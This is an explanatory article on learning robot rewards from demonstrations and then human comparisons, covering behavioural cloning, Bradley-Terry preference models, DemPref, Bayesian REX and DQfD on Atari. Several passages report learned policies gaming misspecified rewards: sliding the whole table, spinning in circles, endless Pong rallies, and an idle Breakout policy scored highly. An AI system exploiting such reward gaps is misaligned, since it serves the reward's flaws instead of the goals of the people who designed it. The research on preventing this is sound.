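# Learning a robot's reward from imitation first and human preferences second

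## How robots learn from demonstrations and from comparisons

People teach robots tasks in two main ways. A person can perform the task while the robot records a demonstration, or watch two attempts by the robot and give a comparison by picking the better one. With either method, an engineer doesn't have to define good performance in code. Many systems use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, but researchers disagree about what the first stage should pass to the second.

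Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a simulated robot arm that carries a full cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop and a seated person. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, taught parts of this task to a physical arm with seven joints. An engineer who wanted to score the arm's behaviour would start with terms for reaching the far side and keeping the cup upright. The laptop needs a term too. Bobu and colleagues used a horizontal distance of 0.3 metres from the laptop, whatever the height of the arm, because coffee can spill onto the laptop from any height. Their term for personal space counts closeness more heavily in front of the person than at the side. Somebody must then set the weights, deciding, for example, how many centimetres of extra clearance from the person are worth one degree of tilt in the cup.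 Few people could do that, though most would recognise a bad run when they saw one. Bobu and colleagues conclude that for real tasks nobody can list in advance every feature that users might care about.

A reward function that leaves something out can lead a robot to behave in ways its designer did not expect. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe two cases from simulation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. A robot whose task was to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

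### Policies, runs and rewards

A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A run is one execution of a policy from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each moment of a run, higher for better, and the sum of those numbers is the run's return. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

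Work on robot arms often keeps the reward simple. Merker and colleagues describe each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

$$r_w(s) = w^\top \phi(s), \qquad R_w(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is a run and $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along it. In their coffee task four features matter: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table and the uprightness of the cup. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker also sit in the scene, and the correct weight on each of these is zero. Learning the reward then means learning $w$. A neural network can replace the weighted sum when nobody knows the right features, at the price of needing more data.

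### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest use of demonstrations skips the reward altogether. Behavioural cloning treats the recorded pairs of state and action as an ordinary supervised learning problem: given this state, predict what the demonstrator did. With $M$ recorded pairs $(s_j, a_j)$ and a policy whose output is $f(s,\theta)$, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the objective as

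$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big).$$

For continuous actions such as joint movements, the loss $\ell$ is commonly the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. For a small set of possible actions, it is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's choice. The robot does not need to act in the world during training. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a human hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

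Errors can compound when a policy trained by imitation acts on its own. A small error puts the robot in a state slightly off the demonstrated path. The recordings hold few examples of such states, so the next action is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so recordings of them contain almost no examples of how to get back to it. Even if a policy errs independently on only one step in a hundred, it completes a 200-step run without an error only about 13% of the time, and in practice the first error makes others more likely.

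*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a well-known fix. The learner runs its own policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data gathered so far. This trains the learner on the states it actually reaches, but the expert must keep supplying correct actions for situations they would never have got into.

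The severity of the drift depends on the kind of action. With discrete actions it seems fairly mild. With continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this as definitive evidence that no change to the learning procedure can avoid the problem. But the earlier paper itself reports preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid it, and finds that expert data with good coverage does. Atari players choose from a short list of joystick moves, so imitation may look more reliable in Atari experiments than it would on a robot arm.

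### Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. The learner starts with a random policy. It runs the policy, estimates a reward that favours the demonstrations over its own behaviour, trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, and repeats these steps until the policy is close to the demonstrator's. Because the learner acts in the environment throughout, it experiences the results of its own mistakes during training, and the resulting policies tend to be more robust than cloned ones. However, each pass requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

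A deeper difficulty is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list this first among the method's limits, writing that a reward generally can't be robustly identified from demonstrations. The coffee task shows one way this happens. If the person sits directly behind the laptop in every demonstration, a wide detour increases the distance to both. A reward based only on distance from the laptop then fits the recordings about as well as one based only on distance from the person, although the two would differ once the person moved to another chair.

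Reward shaping produces a second, subtler family of rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart. Shaping adds a term to the reward that changes its values from step to step and leaves the best policy unchanged. The standard construction picks any function $h$ of the state and pays the robot for increases in it:

$$r'(s_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t) + h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t).$$

Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving $R'(\xi) = R(\xi) + h(s_T) - h(s_0)$. If all runs share the same start state and the same end state, every return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of runs doesn't change. (With a discount factor $\gamma$ the added term becomes $\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$.) If $h$ is minus the distance left to the far side of the desk, for example, the arm gets a little reward for each centimetre of progress, where the original reward might have come only on arrival. Reinforcement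 learning is usually faster with such frequent signals. People also use "reward shaping" more loosely, for any hint that an engineer adds to a reward, and such hints aren't guaranteed to preserve the ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that rewards transformed in this way often encourage behaviour that merely tends to accompany success.

A perfect demonstrator under $r$ is also perfect under $r'$, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards. This doesn't affect the choice of the best policy, but it matters when a person compares short clips. A clip can start and end anywhere, so the leftover $h(\text{end}) - h(\text{start})$ can differ between the two clips. As a result, $r$ and $r'$ can predict opposite preferences between the clips even though they agree about the whole task.

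### Learning from comparisons

To learn from comparisons, the robot needs a model of how people answer them. Nearly all the work in this area uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a person compares runs $A$ and $B$, the model gives the probability of choosing $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Suppose the current reward model assigns a return of 2 to a run that swings wide of the seated person and a return of 1 to a run that brushes past. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. If the returns differed by 3, the chance would be 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Chess ratings work the same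 way, since the difference between two players' ratings determines the odds of a win.

Training adjusts the reward model $\hat r$ until its predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A)\Big],$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the person chose $A$, the reverse if they chose $B$, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the answer that the model expected costs $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ and the surprising answer costs $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Gradient descent on this loss raises the return of runs that people chose and lowers the return of runs they passed over, and it pushes hardest where the prediction was most wrong.

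In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this to deep neural networks. Earlier systems had mostly relied on hand-coded features and small control problems. Theirs ran three processes side by side: a policy acted and improved against the current reward model, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model retrained on all the answers so far. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, one mistaken answer on a pair with a return gap of 10 produces a loss of about 10. The adjustment reduces this to about 3, so a single careless answer cannot dominate the training.

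On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human answers worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 answers led to substantial learning in most games, but on Q\*bert the system never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip and land upright, a task with no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The evidence is limited because the curves with real human answers come from single training runs, the authors themselves gave the answers for the backflip, and all the experiments took place in simulators. The policy also started untrained, with no imitation stage.

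In a control experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none during training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the difference between the two. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless identical rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

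### What each signal is good for

A demonstration gives a robot more information than a comparison does. One run of the simulated arm used by Merker and colleagues has 21 waypoints with seven joint angles each, so a single demonstration supplies 147 numbers chosen more or less on purpose, though neighbouring waypoints are far from independent. A choice between two runs carries at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable. If the robot already expects the first option with 73% probability, the maximum is about 0.84 bits. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, which limits the rate to roughly 700 to 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the practical figure at a few hundred bits an hour in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

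A demonstration can be no better than the person giving it. Steering a robot arm by remote control is hard because, as Palan and colleagues point out, the controls are noisy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Even a fluent demonstrator has limited attention. In the coffee task described by Merker and colleagues, a teacher takes care over the laptop but neglects the distance to the person. That distance is an underspecified feature, meaning that it matters to the teacher but the demonstrations did not reliably convey it. Ibarz and colleagues write that a policy trained purely by imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. People also do not always want a machine to imitate them. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves.

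Comparisons avoid much of this, since judging takes less skill than doing. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the athlete's performance. Comparisons also cover the robot's own behavior, including the off-path states where a cloned policy goes wrong. But a person can only rank the runs they are shown. If both runs come from an untrained arm flailing over the desk, the robot learns almost nothing about personal space from the answer. The best reason for putting imitation first therefore seems to be that it produces runs worth comparing, rather than that it saves human time.

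### The two-stage loop

Methods differ in the details, but most follow the same outline.

1. A person demonstrates the task, perhaps ten times, by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand.
2. The robot imitates. Behavioural cloning, or another method of learning from demonstrations, yields the imitated policy.
3. The learner forms a seed reward, its estimate of the reward before any comparison. Some methods leave this nearly empty.
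4. The robot runs its current policy several times and stores the runs.
5. The person compares pairs of runs, or clips from them. The learner may draw the pairs at random or select those whose answers it expects to be most informative.
6. The learner updates the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, typically with the cross-entropy loss above.
7. Reinforcement learning, or a planner, retrains the policy to earn a high return under the updated reward model.
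8. Steps 4 to 7 repeat. Each pass is one round.

The process repeats because of results like the one in Pong. After each round, the policy reaches states that earlier comparisons never covered, and the reward model's scores for those states are guesses until someone judges new runs.

Methods differ mainly in step 3, in what they take from imitation besides a robot that can more or less do the task. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, takes a probability distribution over the reward weights $w$, which the comparisons then narrow. Ibarz and colleagues use imitation chiefly to get a starting policy and leave most of the reward to the comparisons. The demonstrations can also be turned into comparisons, on the assumption that a demonstration beats whatever the untrained or half-trained robot does. Other methods derive a reward from the probabilities that the imitated policy assigns to actions.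 The last option is to learn a progress score that rises as the task nears completion, which people then correct where it rises for the wrong reasons. The choice determines what the comparisons have to do. If the teacher neglected the seated person, a seed reward may start with a confident but wrong weight on the distance to that person, and the early answers go to correcting it. A starting policy alone avoids this problem, but the comparisons then have to supply the whole reward, including the laptop and the tilt of the cup, at one bit or less per answer.

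## Demonstrations as a first belief about the reward

DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, treats demonstrations as evidence about the reward. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the reward weights. A demonstration raises the probability of the settings under which it scores well, and each comparison then adjusts the same probabilities. A demonstration can make most of the possible rewards improbable with little effort, but later comparisons can still reverse this because no probability ever drops to exactly zero. The distribution also shows what the learner still doesn't know, so a program can calculate which question would teach it most and whether any question is still worth a person's time. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended DemPref and worked out most of the theory in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

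### From demonstrations to a belief

DemPref scores a run by $w^\top \Phi(\xi)$, as in the coffee task, and takes the features as given. Doubling every weight doesn't change which of two runs is better, so the method limits $w$ to vectors of length at most one. Before the first demonstration, all of these vectors are equally likely.

The method also needs a model of the demonstrator. DemPref assumes a noisily optimal person, whose chance of giving a particular run rises exponentially with its return:

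$$P(\xi^D \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta^D\, w^\top \Phi(\xi^D)\big).$$

The constant $\beta^D$ sets how much to trust the demonstrator. At zero the demonstrations are random and carry no information, and at very high values the person almost never gives anything but the best run. Bıyık and colleagues mostly used 0.02, though the number means little without the scale of the features. If the demonstrations are independent of each other once $w$ is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities together, and the belief after all of them is

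$$b^0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, w^\top \sum_i \Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big)\, P(w).$$

The demonstrations affect the belief only through the sum of their feature vectors. The belief is densest where $w$ points in the same direction as this sum, and it becomes more concentrated as the sum gets longer. Three similar demonstrations triple the exponent whether or not they are good, so poor demonstrations can do harm.

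The first formula uses $\propto$ because it leaves out a divisor. To turn the exponential into a probability, one has to divide it by its total over every run that the person could have given. DemPref's belief omits this total, even though it depends on $w$. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, prove that for a linear reward with weights of length one, the omission is harmless only if the feature vectors of all possible runs form a sphere centred on zero. Real features rarely meet this condition. Distance to the laptop, for example, is always positive, so under the shortened formula even a demonstration that passes close to the laptop shifts the belief towards rewarding distance.

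The error can be large. In Hoegerman and Losey's example, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup, and the robot weighs two candidate rewards, one for horizontal and one for vertical. The horizontal reward's best possible score is −5, while the vertical reward never falls below −1.57. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and the trust constant is 1, the full calculation gives the horizontal reward a probability of about 95%, but the shortened one gives it about 3%.

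One way to correct for the missing total is to estimate it from randomly sampled runs. Another is to replace it with the score of the best run, which becomes accurate as the demonstrator approaches perfection. Hoegerman and Losey's method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, simulates a demonstration for each candidate reward and uses it to cancel the unknown totals. It recovered rewards more accurately than the other approximations in their simulations and user studies. When $\beta^D$ is small, the missing total has roughly the effect of subtracting the average run's features from the demonstrated ones, so centring the features in advance is a partial fix that takes little computation.

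Once the belief includes comparisons, it has no convenient formula, so DemPref represents it with a set of samples. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm starts at some $w$, proposes a small random change, and divides the belief at the new point by the belief at the old one. It accepts the move if the ratio is at least one, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. After enough steps, it has visited each region of weights about in proportion to that region's probability under the belief.

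### One update with numbers

The coffee task might have three candidate rewards. The first depends mainly on distance from the laptop, the second mainly on distance from the person, and the third only on keeping the cup upright. They start out equally probable. The teacher then demonstrates a run that stays far from the laptop and passes fairly close to the person. If this demonstration is six times as likely under the laptop reward as under the cup reward, and three times as likely under the person reward as under the cup reward, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

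Next the robot shows two runs with the cup equally upright. Run A stays far from the person and passes close to the laptop, and run B does the opposite. The teacher picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of this answer under that candidate, then rescales the products to sum to one.

| Candidate reward | After the demonstration | Chance it gave to "A" | Product | After the answer |
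|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly laptop | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mainly person | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Only the cup | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

One answer has overturned the demonstration's ranking. A second answer with the same predicted chances would bring the three probabilities to about 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The correction was quick because the demonstration had left the person reward at 0.3. If it had left that reward at 0.01, one such answer would have raised it only to a few percent.

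### Choosing the next comparison

Finding the best whole sequence of questions, each depending on the answers so far, is computationally intractable in general. DemPref therefore picks the best single question, updates the belief, and picks again. The 2019 version scored questions by volume removal, which is the average amount of probability an answer removes before rescaling. In the example, the products in the table sum to 0.41, so the answer "A" removed 0.59, and "B" would have removed 0.41. The question's score is therefore $0.41 \times 0.59 + 0.59 \times 0.41 \approx 0.48$.

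This measure fails when the robot shows the same run twice. Every candidate gives each answer a chance of one half, so any answer removes 0.5, and the pointless question scores higher than the useful one. After rescaling, the belief is exactly where it started. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no two-option question can score higher than a pair of identical runs. The same flaw favours pairs that a person can hardly tell apart. In their example, an automated car doesn't know what merging speed its owner likes between 20 and 30 miles an hour, and asks the owner to compare 24.9 with 25.1.

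They replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about $w$. With $q$ for the answer, $Q$ for the question and $H$ for entropy in bits, one can write it as

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is under the current belief. The second measures how unpredictable it would be to someone who already knew the reward, which reflects how hard the person finds the choice. For the question about runs A and B, the terms are 0.98 and 0.75 bits, so the gain is 0.23 bits. For two identical runs, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A question scores high only if the candidates disagree about the answer and the person can answer confidently. Calculating the score takes about as much computing as volume removal.

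Bıyık and colleagues gave each participant 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal. Fifteen people answered for a simulated car and a simulated object-tossing robot, and twelve answered for a physical Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-joint arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from information-gain questions. With simulated people, information gain learned faster on all four tasks. It stayed ahead when people could answer "about equal", although that option helped volume removal considerably because identical pairs no longer got the top score.

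DemPref can also include the demonstration in its questions. This helps because an optimiser that searches over robot motions may produce two runs that are both bad. In a variant called Iterated Correction, Palan and colleagues show the person the demonstration and two generated runs. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked run appears again in the next question with two new ones, so every question contains at least one reasonable run. The probability of a ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the Bradley-Terry idea repeatedly, multiplying the chance of picking the top run from all three by the chance of picking the next from the remaining two.

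Iterated Correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. On a simulated driving task with a low-quality demonstration, plain DemPref needed far more than 25 questions to match what Iterated Correction reached in 10. With a high-quality demonstration, it needed about 20. On a simulated moon lander, it needed about 20 questions with a low-quality demonstration and about 15 with a high-quality one, though the gain from Iterated Correction in the high-quality case was not statistically significant.

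### Why demonstrations come first, and when to stop

Someone could equally well ask questions first and collect demonstrations afterwards. Bıyık and colleagues argue against this order with a short proof. Information adds up in stages, so the total from demonstrations $D$ followed by answers is the information in $D$ plus whatever the answers add to it. Write $q^*$ for answers to questions chosen after seeing the demonstrations, and $\tilde q$ for answers to questions chosen without them. Then

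$$I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid D).$$

The right-hand side is also the total for the reverse order, because the same demonstrations and answers carry the same information whichever comes first. The left-hand side is at least as large because the learner could choose its questions with more evidence. In the coffee task, a learner that has seen the wide detour around the laptop doesn't need to ask whether laptops matter at all.

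The proof assumes that the demonstrations are passive, meaning that the teacher would give the same ones before or after the questions. A teacher who learned from the questions what the robot was missing, and then demonstrated it, would break this assumption and might make the later demonstration more useful. The proof also assumes that the models of the demonstrator and of the answers are right. The theorem measures information under those models, and a wrong model can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward. The proof also has a gap. The inequality follows immediately for one question, but for a series it requires that questions chosen one at a time after the demonstrations do at least as well as any other series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions this way has no such guarantee for information gain.

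Their experiment suggests that the order matters, but not much. They used simulated people, with one near-perfect demonstration and 15 questions, on four tasks with 100 random true rewards for each. Putting the demonstration first was consistently slightly better, with the smallest difference on the Fetch arm. Omitting the demonstration worsened the results much more than changing the order, especially in the early questions. They used a single demonstration because the difference between the orders almost vanished with several. The software library *APReL* (2021) also puts demonstrations first and cites the proof that this order is optimal, which slightly overstates what the proof supports.

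The same framework gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question gets a penalty $c(Q)$, in bits, for the time and effort of answering it. The robot asks the question with the largest $I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$ and stops when even that is negative. Planning several questions ahead wouldn't help at that point, because on average a question gives no more information after other answers than it would now. If the best question loses 0.1 bits net, any five questions together lose at least 0.5. In simulation, with smaller penalties for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, the rule stopped near the point where total information minus total penalty peaked. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The rule also relies on the current belief, so a belief that is confident and wrong could end the questions too early.

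### How much one demonstration saved

Palan and colleagues measured the benefit of a demonstration on three simulated tasks. In Driver, a car had to travel safely down a highway; in Lander, a spacecraft had to reach its pad; and in Fetch, a robot arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. They fixed a true set of weights for each task and used a planner to produce near-optimal demonstrations. They scored the learned belief by its average cosine with the true weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They ran each condition eight times and used volume removal to choose the questions.

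| Task | One demonstration plus comparisons | Comparisons alone, to reach the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration replaced 10 to 25 answers. The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves. The problems were small, with three or four features, and the simulated teacher's answers followed the model exactly. On a harder task, one demonstration could replace more or fewer answers.

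In the main user study, 15 people taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal past an obstacle while keeping low. Each person used two systems. The first, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, infers a distribution over rewards from demonstrations alone, and each person gave it five by steering the arm from a keyboard. The second, DemPref, used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because a simulated teacher reached similar accuracy with both systems. They then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran it on the real arm in a changed layout.

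Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use it again, both with $p = 0.0201$. The demonstration-only reward often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm didn't try to reach the goal when the obstacle was closer to it. The demonstrations were poor. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work shows one in which the arm moves jerkily and stops short of the target, even though the user had long experience controlling robots.

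However, people did not find DemPref easier to use ($p = 0.297$). Each question took about 45 seconds to compute, which meant about 11 minutes of waiting over 15 questions. The program couldn't prepare questions in advance because each depended on the last answer. One participant said the demonstration-only system took less time overall. The study showed that comparisons improved on demonstrations with a real arm and real people, but it had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration speeds up learning from comparisons comes from simulation.

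### When the reward is a neural network

DemPref needs someone to supply the features. Bıyık and colleagues list this among its limits and expect a nonlinear version to be hard to build. A neural network can learn its own features from images, but Bayesian inference then takes a lot of computation for two reasons. A belief over thousands or millions of network weights is hard to sample, and standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to work out how an optimal agent would act under each candidate reward before it can calculate how likely the demonstrations were. For an Atari game, a single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics card.

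Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid both problems with a method called Bayesian REX. They first train a network on the demonstrations to compress each game screen into 64 numbers. Its training tasks include predicting the next screen, the action taken between two screens and the time between them. They then freeze everything except the last layer. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, $w^\top \phi(s)$, but the network has learned the features. The program adds up the features of each demonstration once and stores the totals, so testing a new $w$ takes only a few multiplications.

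Bayesian REX also changes the evidence about $w$. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of ranked demonstrations instead of computing how likely each demonstration is under a given reward, so it never has to solve the game. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, and with those a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Policies trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout they scored about 391 on average, against 32 for the best demonstration. However, the rankings were error-free because they came from the true game scores. On small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no human ranking, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX.

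A frozen network can express only rewards built from the features it learned beforehand. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the whole network vary, but only in a limited number of directions. They write its weights as

$$\theta(z) = A z + \theta_*,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a starting network fitted to a small set of answered comparisons, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers and the fixed matrix $A$ turns those numbers into changes across all the weights. They obtain $A$ from the directions in which the weights moved during the initial training, or simply at random. The belief is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over $z$. After each answer an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy readings, shifts and narrows it. The filter uses only the newest answer, so the program never retrains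 on old ones. To choose a question, it samples 100 networks from the belief and computes information gain as before.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 computer-generated answers each. Their method predicted held-out answers at least as well as four alternatives. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and over 40 times faster than sampling the last layer, the approach closest to Bayesian REX. But when they trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the methods performed similarly. A single bell curve also can't represent a group of people who want different things, and every method did poorly on answers from a crowd.

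Both methods omit part of DemPref. Bayesian REX needs ranked demonstrations to learn anything about the reward weights, and the subspace method starts from answered comparisons and doesn't use demonstrations. The full method, in which an unranked demonstration sets the initial belief and chosen questions refine it, is still used mainly with linear rewards. Merker and colleagues used it for such rewards in 2026, correcting the prior so that the belief is flat again on features the teacher neglected.

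### Questions from a bank and questions from a policy

All these methods for choosing questions assume that the learner can show people almost any run. Palan and colleagues computed new motions with an optimiser. Bıyık and colleagues drew from 500,000 random pairs, Merker and colleagues from a bank of 50,000 simulated runs, and Zhou and Biyik from fixed datasets. None of them retrained a policy between questions. In the two-stage loop, the runs come from the current policy.

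This narrows the choice of questions. If the imitated policy always passes the seated person at about the same distance, comparing two of its runs won't show how much that distance matters, however a program chooses the pair. A bank of varied runs would contain a pair that does. Deliberately varying the policy can restore some of the range, but every extra run on a physical arm takes time and may spill the coffee.

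The guarantee behind the stopping rule also weakens. Its proof compares the best question available now with all later ones, so it assumes that the set of possible questions stays the same. When a round of training changes the policy, the policy produces new runs, which make new questions possible. A learner that correctly finds no question worth asking in round three may therefore find one in round four.

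But runs from the policy have an advantage over a fixed bank because they show what the current reward leads to. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues scored a policy that never releases the ball and so never earns a point. Bayesian REX predicted an average return of 41 for it, but only 14 for a partly trained player that actually scored 41 points. The best policy trained on the learned reward played very well, but so differently from any demonstration that its pessimistic estimate, the value at the fifth percentile of the belief, was −370. Brown and colleagues then added one run from each policy to the ranking, with the strong player at the top and the idle one at the bottom, and recomputed the belief. The idle policy's average fell to −5, and the strong player's pessimistic estimate rose to 289. The original 12 demonstrations could not have corrected either estimate, because none of them resembled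 those two runs.

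## Imitation as the starting policy, with the reward learned from comparisons

If a learner asks the teacher about runs of its current policy, that policy has to produce runs worth judging. Some researchers therefore use demonstrations only to train a competent policy, and learn the reward from comparisons. In the coffee task, the arm would learn from the recordings how to carry a cup across the desk, and the teacher would then judge its trips. This keeps the teacher's oversights out of the reward and removes the need for DemPref's model of the demonstrator, but all the information about the reward has to come from the comparisons.

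Ibarz and colleagues tested this approach on nine Atari games. Their main argument is that random exploration reaches few different situations, whereas someone who knows the game can lead the agent to the parts where choices matter.

### A learner that never stops imitating

Their agent learns by deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD, which Todd Hester and colleagues published in 2018. A neural network estimates $Q(o,a)$, the discounted return to expect after taking action $a$ on seeing observation $o$ and playing well from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves that falls from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps. In a deterministic game, correct estimates satisfy the Bellman equation,

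$$Q(o_t, a_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(o_{t+1}, a),$$

and training shrinks the gap between the two sides. The reward $r$ comes from the reward model, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

A second loss handles the imitation. For each demonstrated step, with $a_E$ for the expert's action, it is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o, a_E),$$

where the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other. If the network values the expert's action at 3.0 and the best alternative at 2.6, the loss is 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6. It reaches zero only when the expert's action leads by a full point. Ordinary behavioural cloning would produce a probability for each action and no estimate of returns. The margin loss stores the imitated skill in the same numbers that Q-learning goes on to improve.

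The program permanently keeps the demonstrations in memory, alongside the agent's most recent million steps, and applies the imitation loss whenever training samples a demonstration. Imitation therefore keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's choices throughout training, not only at the start.

### The protocol, step by step

An expert game tester provided the demonstrations, playing three to nine episodes of each game. At 15 steps a second, this is 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

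The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the Bellman part of the loss is mostly noise and the agent learns from the margin loss. The agent then plays, and the program cuts these initial runs into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each. An annotator receives 500 random pairs of clips and, for each pair, chooses the better clip, rates them equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare. The program discards the pairs that can't be compared. In some experiments it also adds pairs in which a demonstration is automatically ranked above an initial run.

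The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss. Then the agent pretrains on the demonstrations a second time, for 60,000 batches. The first pretraining was necessary to get runs that an annotator could usefully judge, but its return estimates were based on random rewards. The Bellman part of the loss needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward model was still untrained. Without the second pretraining, the agent would presumably start acting with estimates that rank the expert's moves first but have little relation to the learned reward.

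The main loop has 500 rounds. In each, the agent plays and trains for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels random pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the labels so far. When the program draws old experience from memory, it recomputes the rewards with the newest model. Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing clips by the disagreement among several reward models, but this did no better than random choice and slowed the updates.

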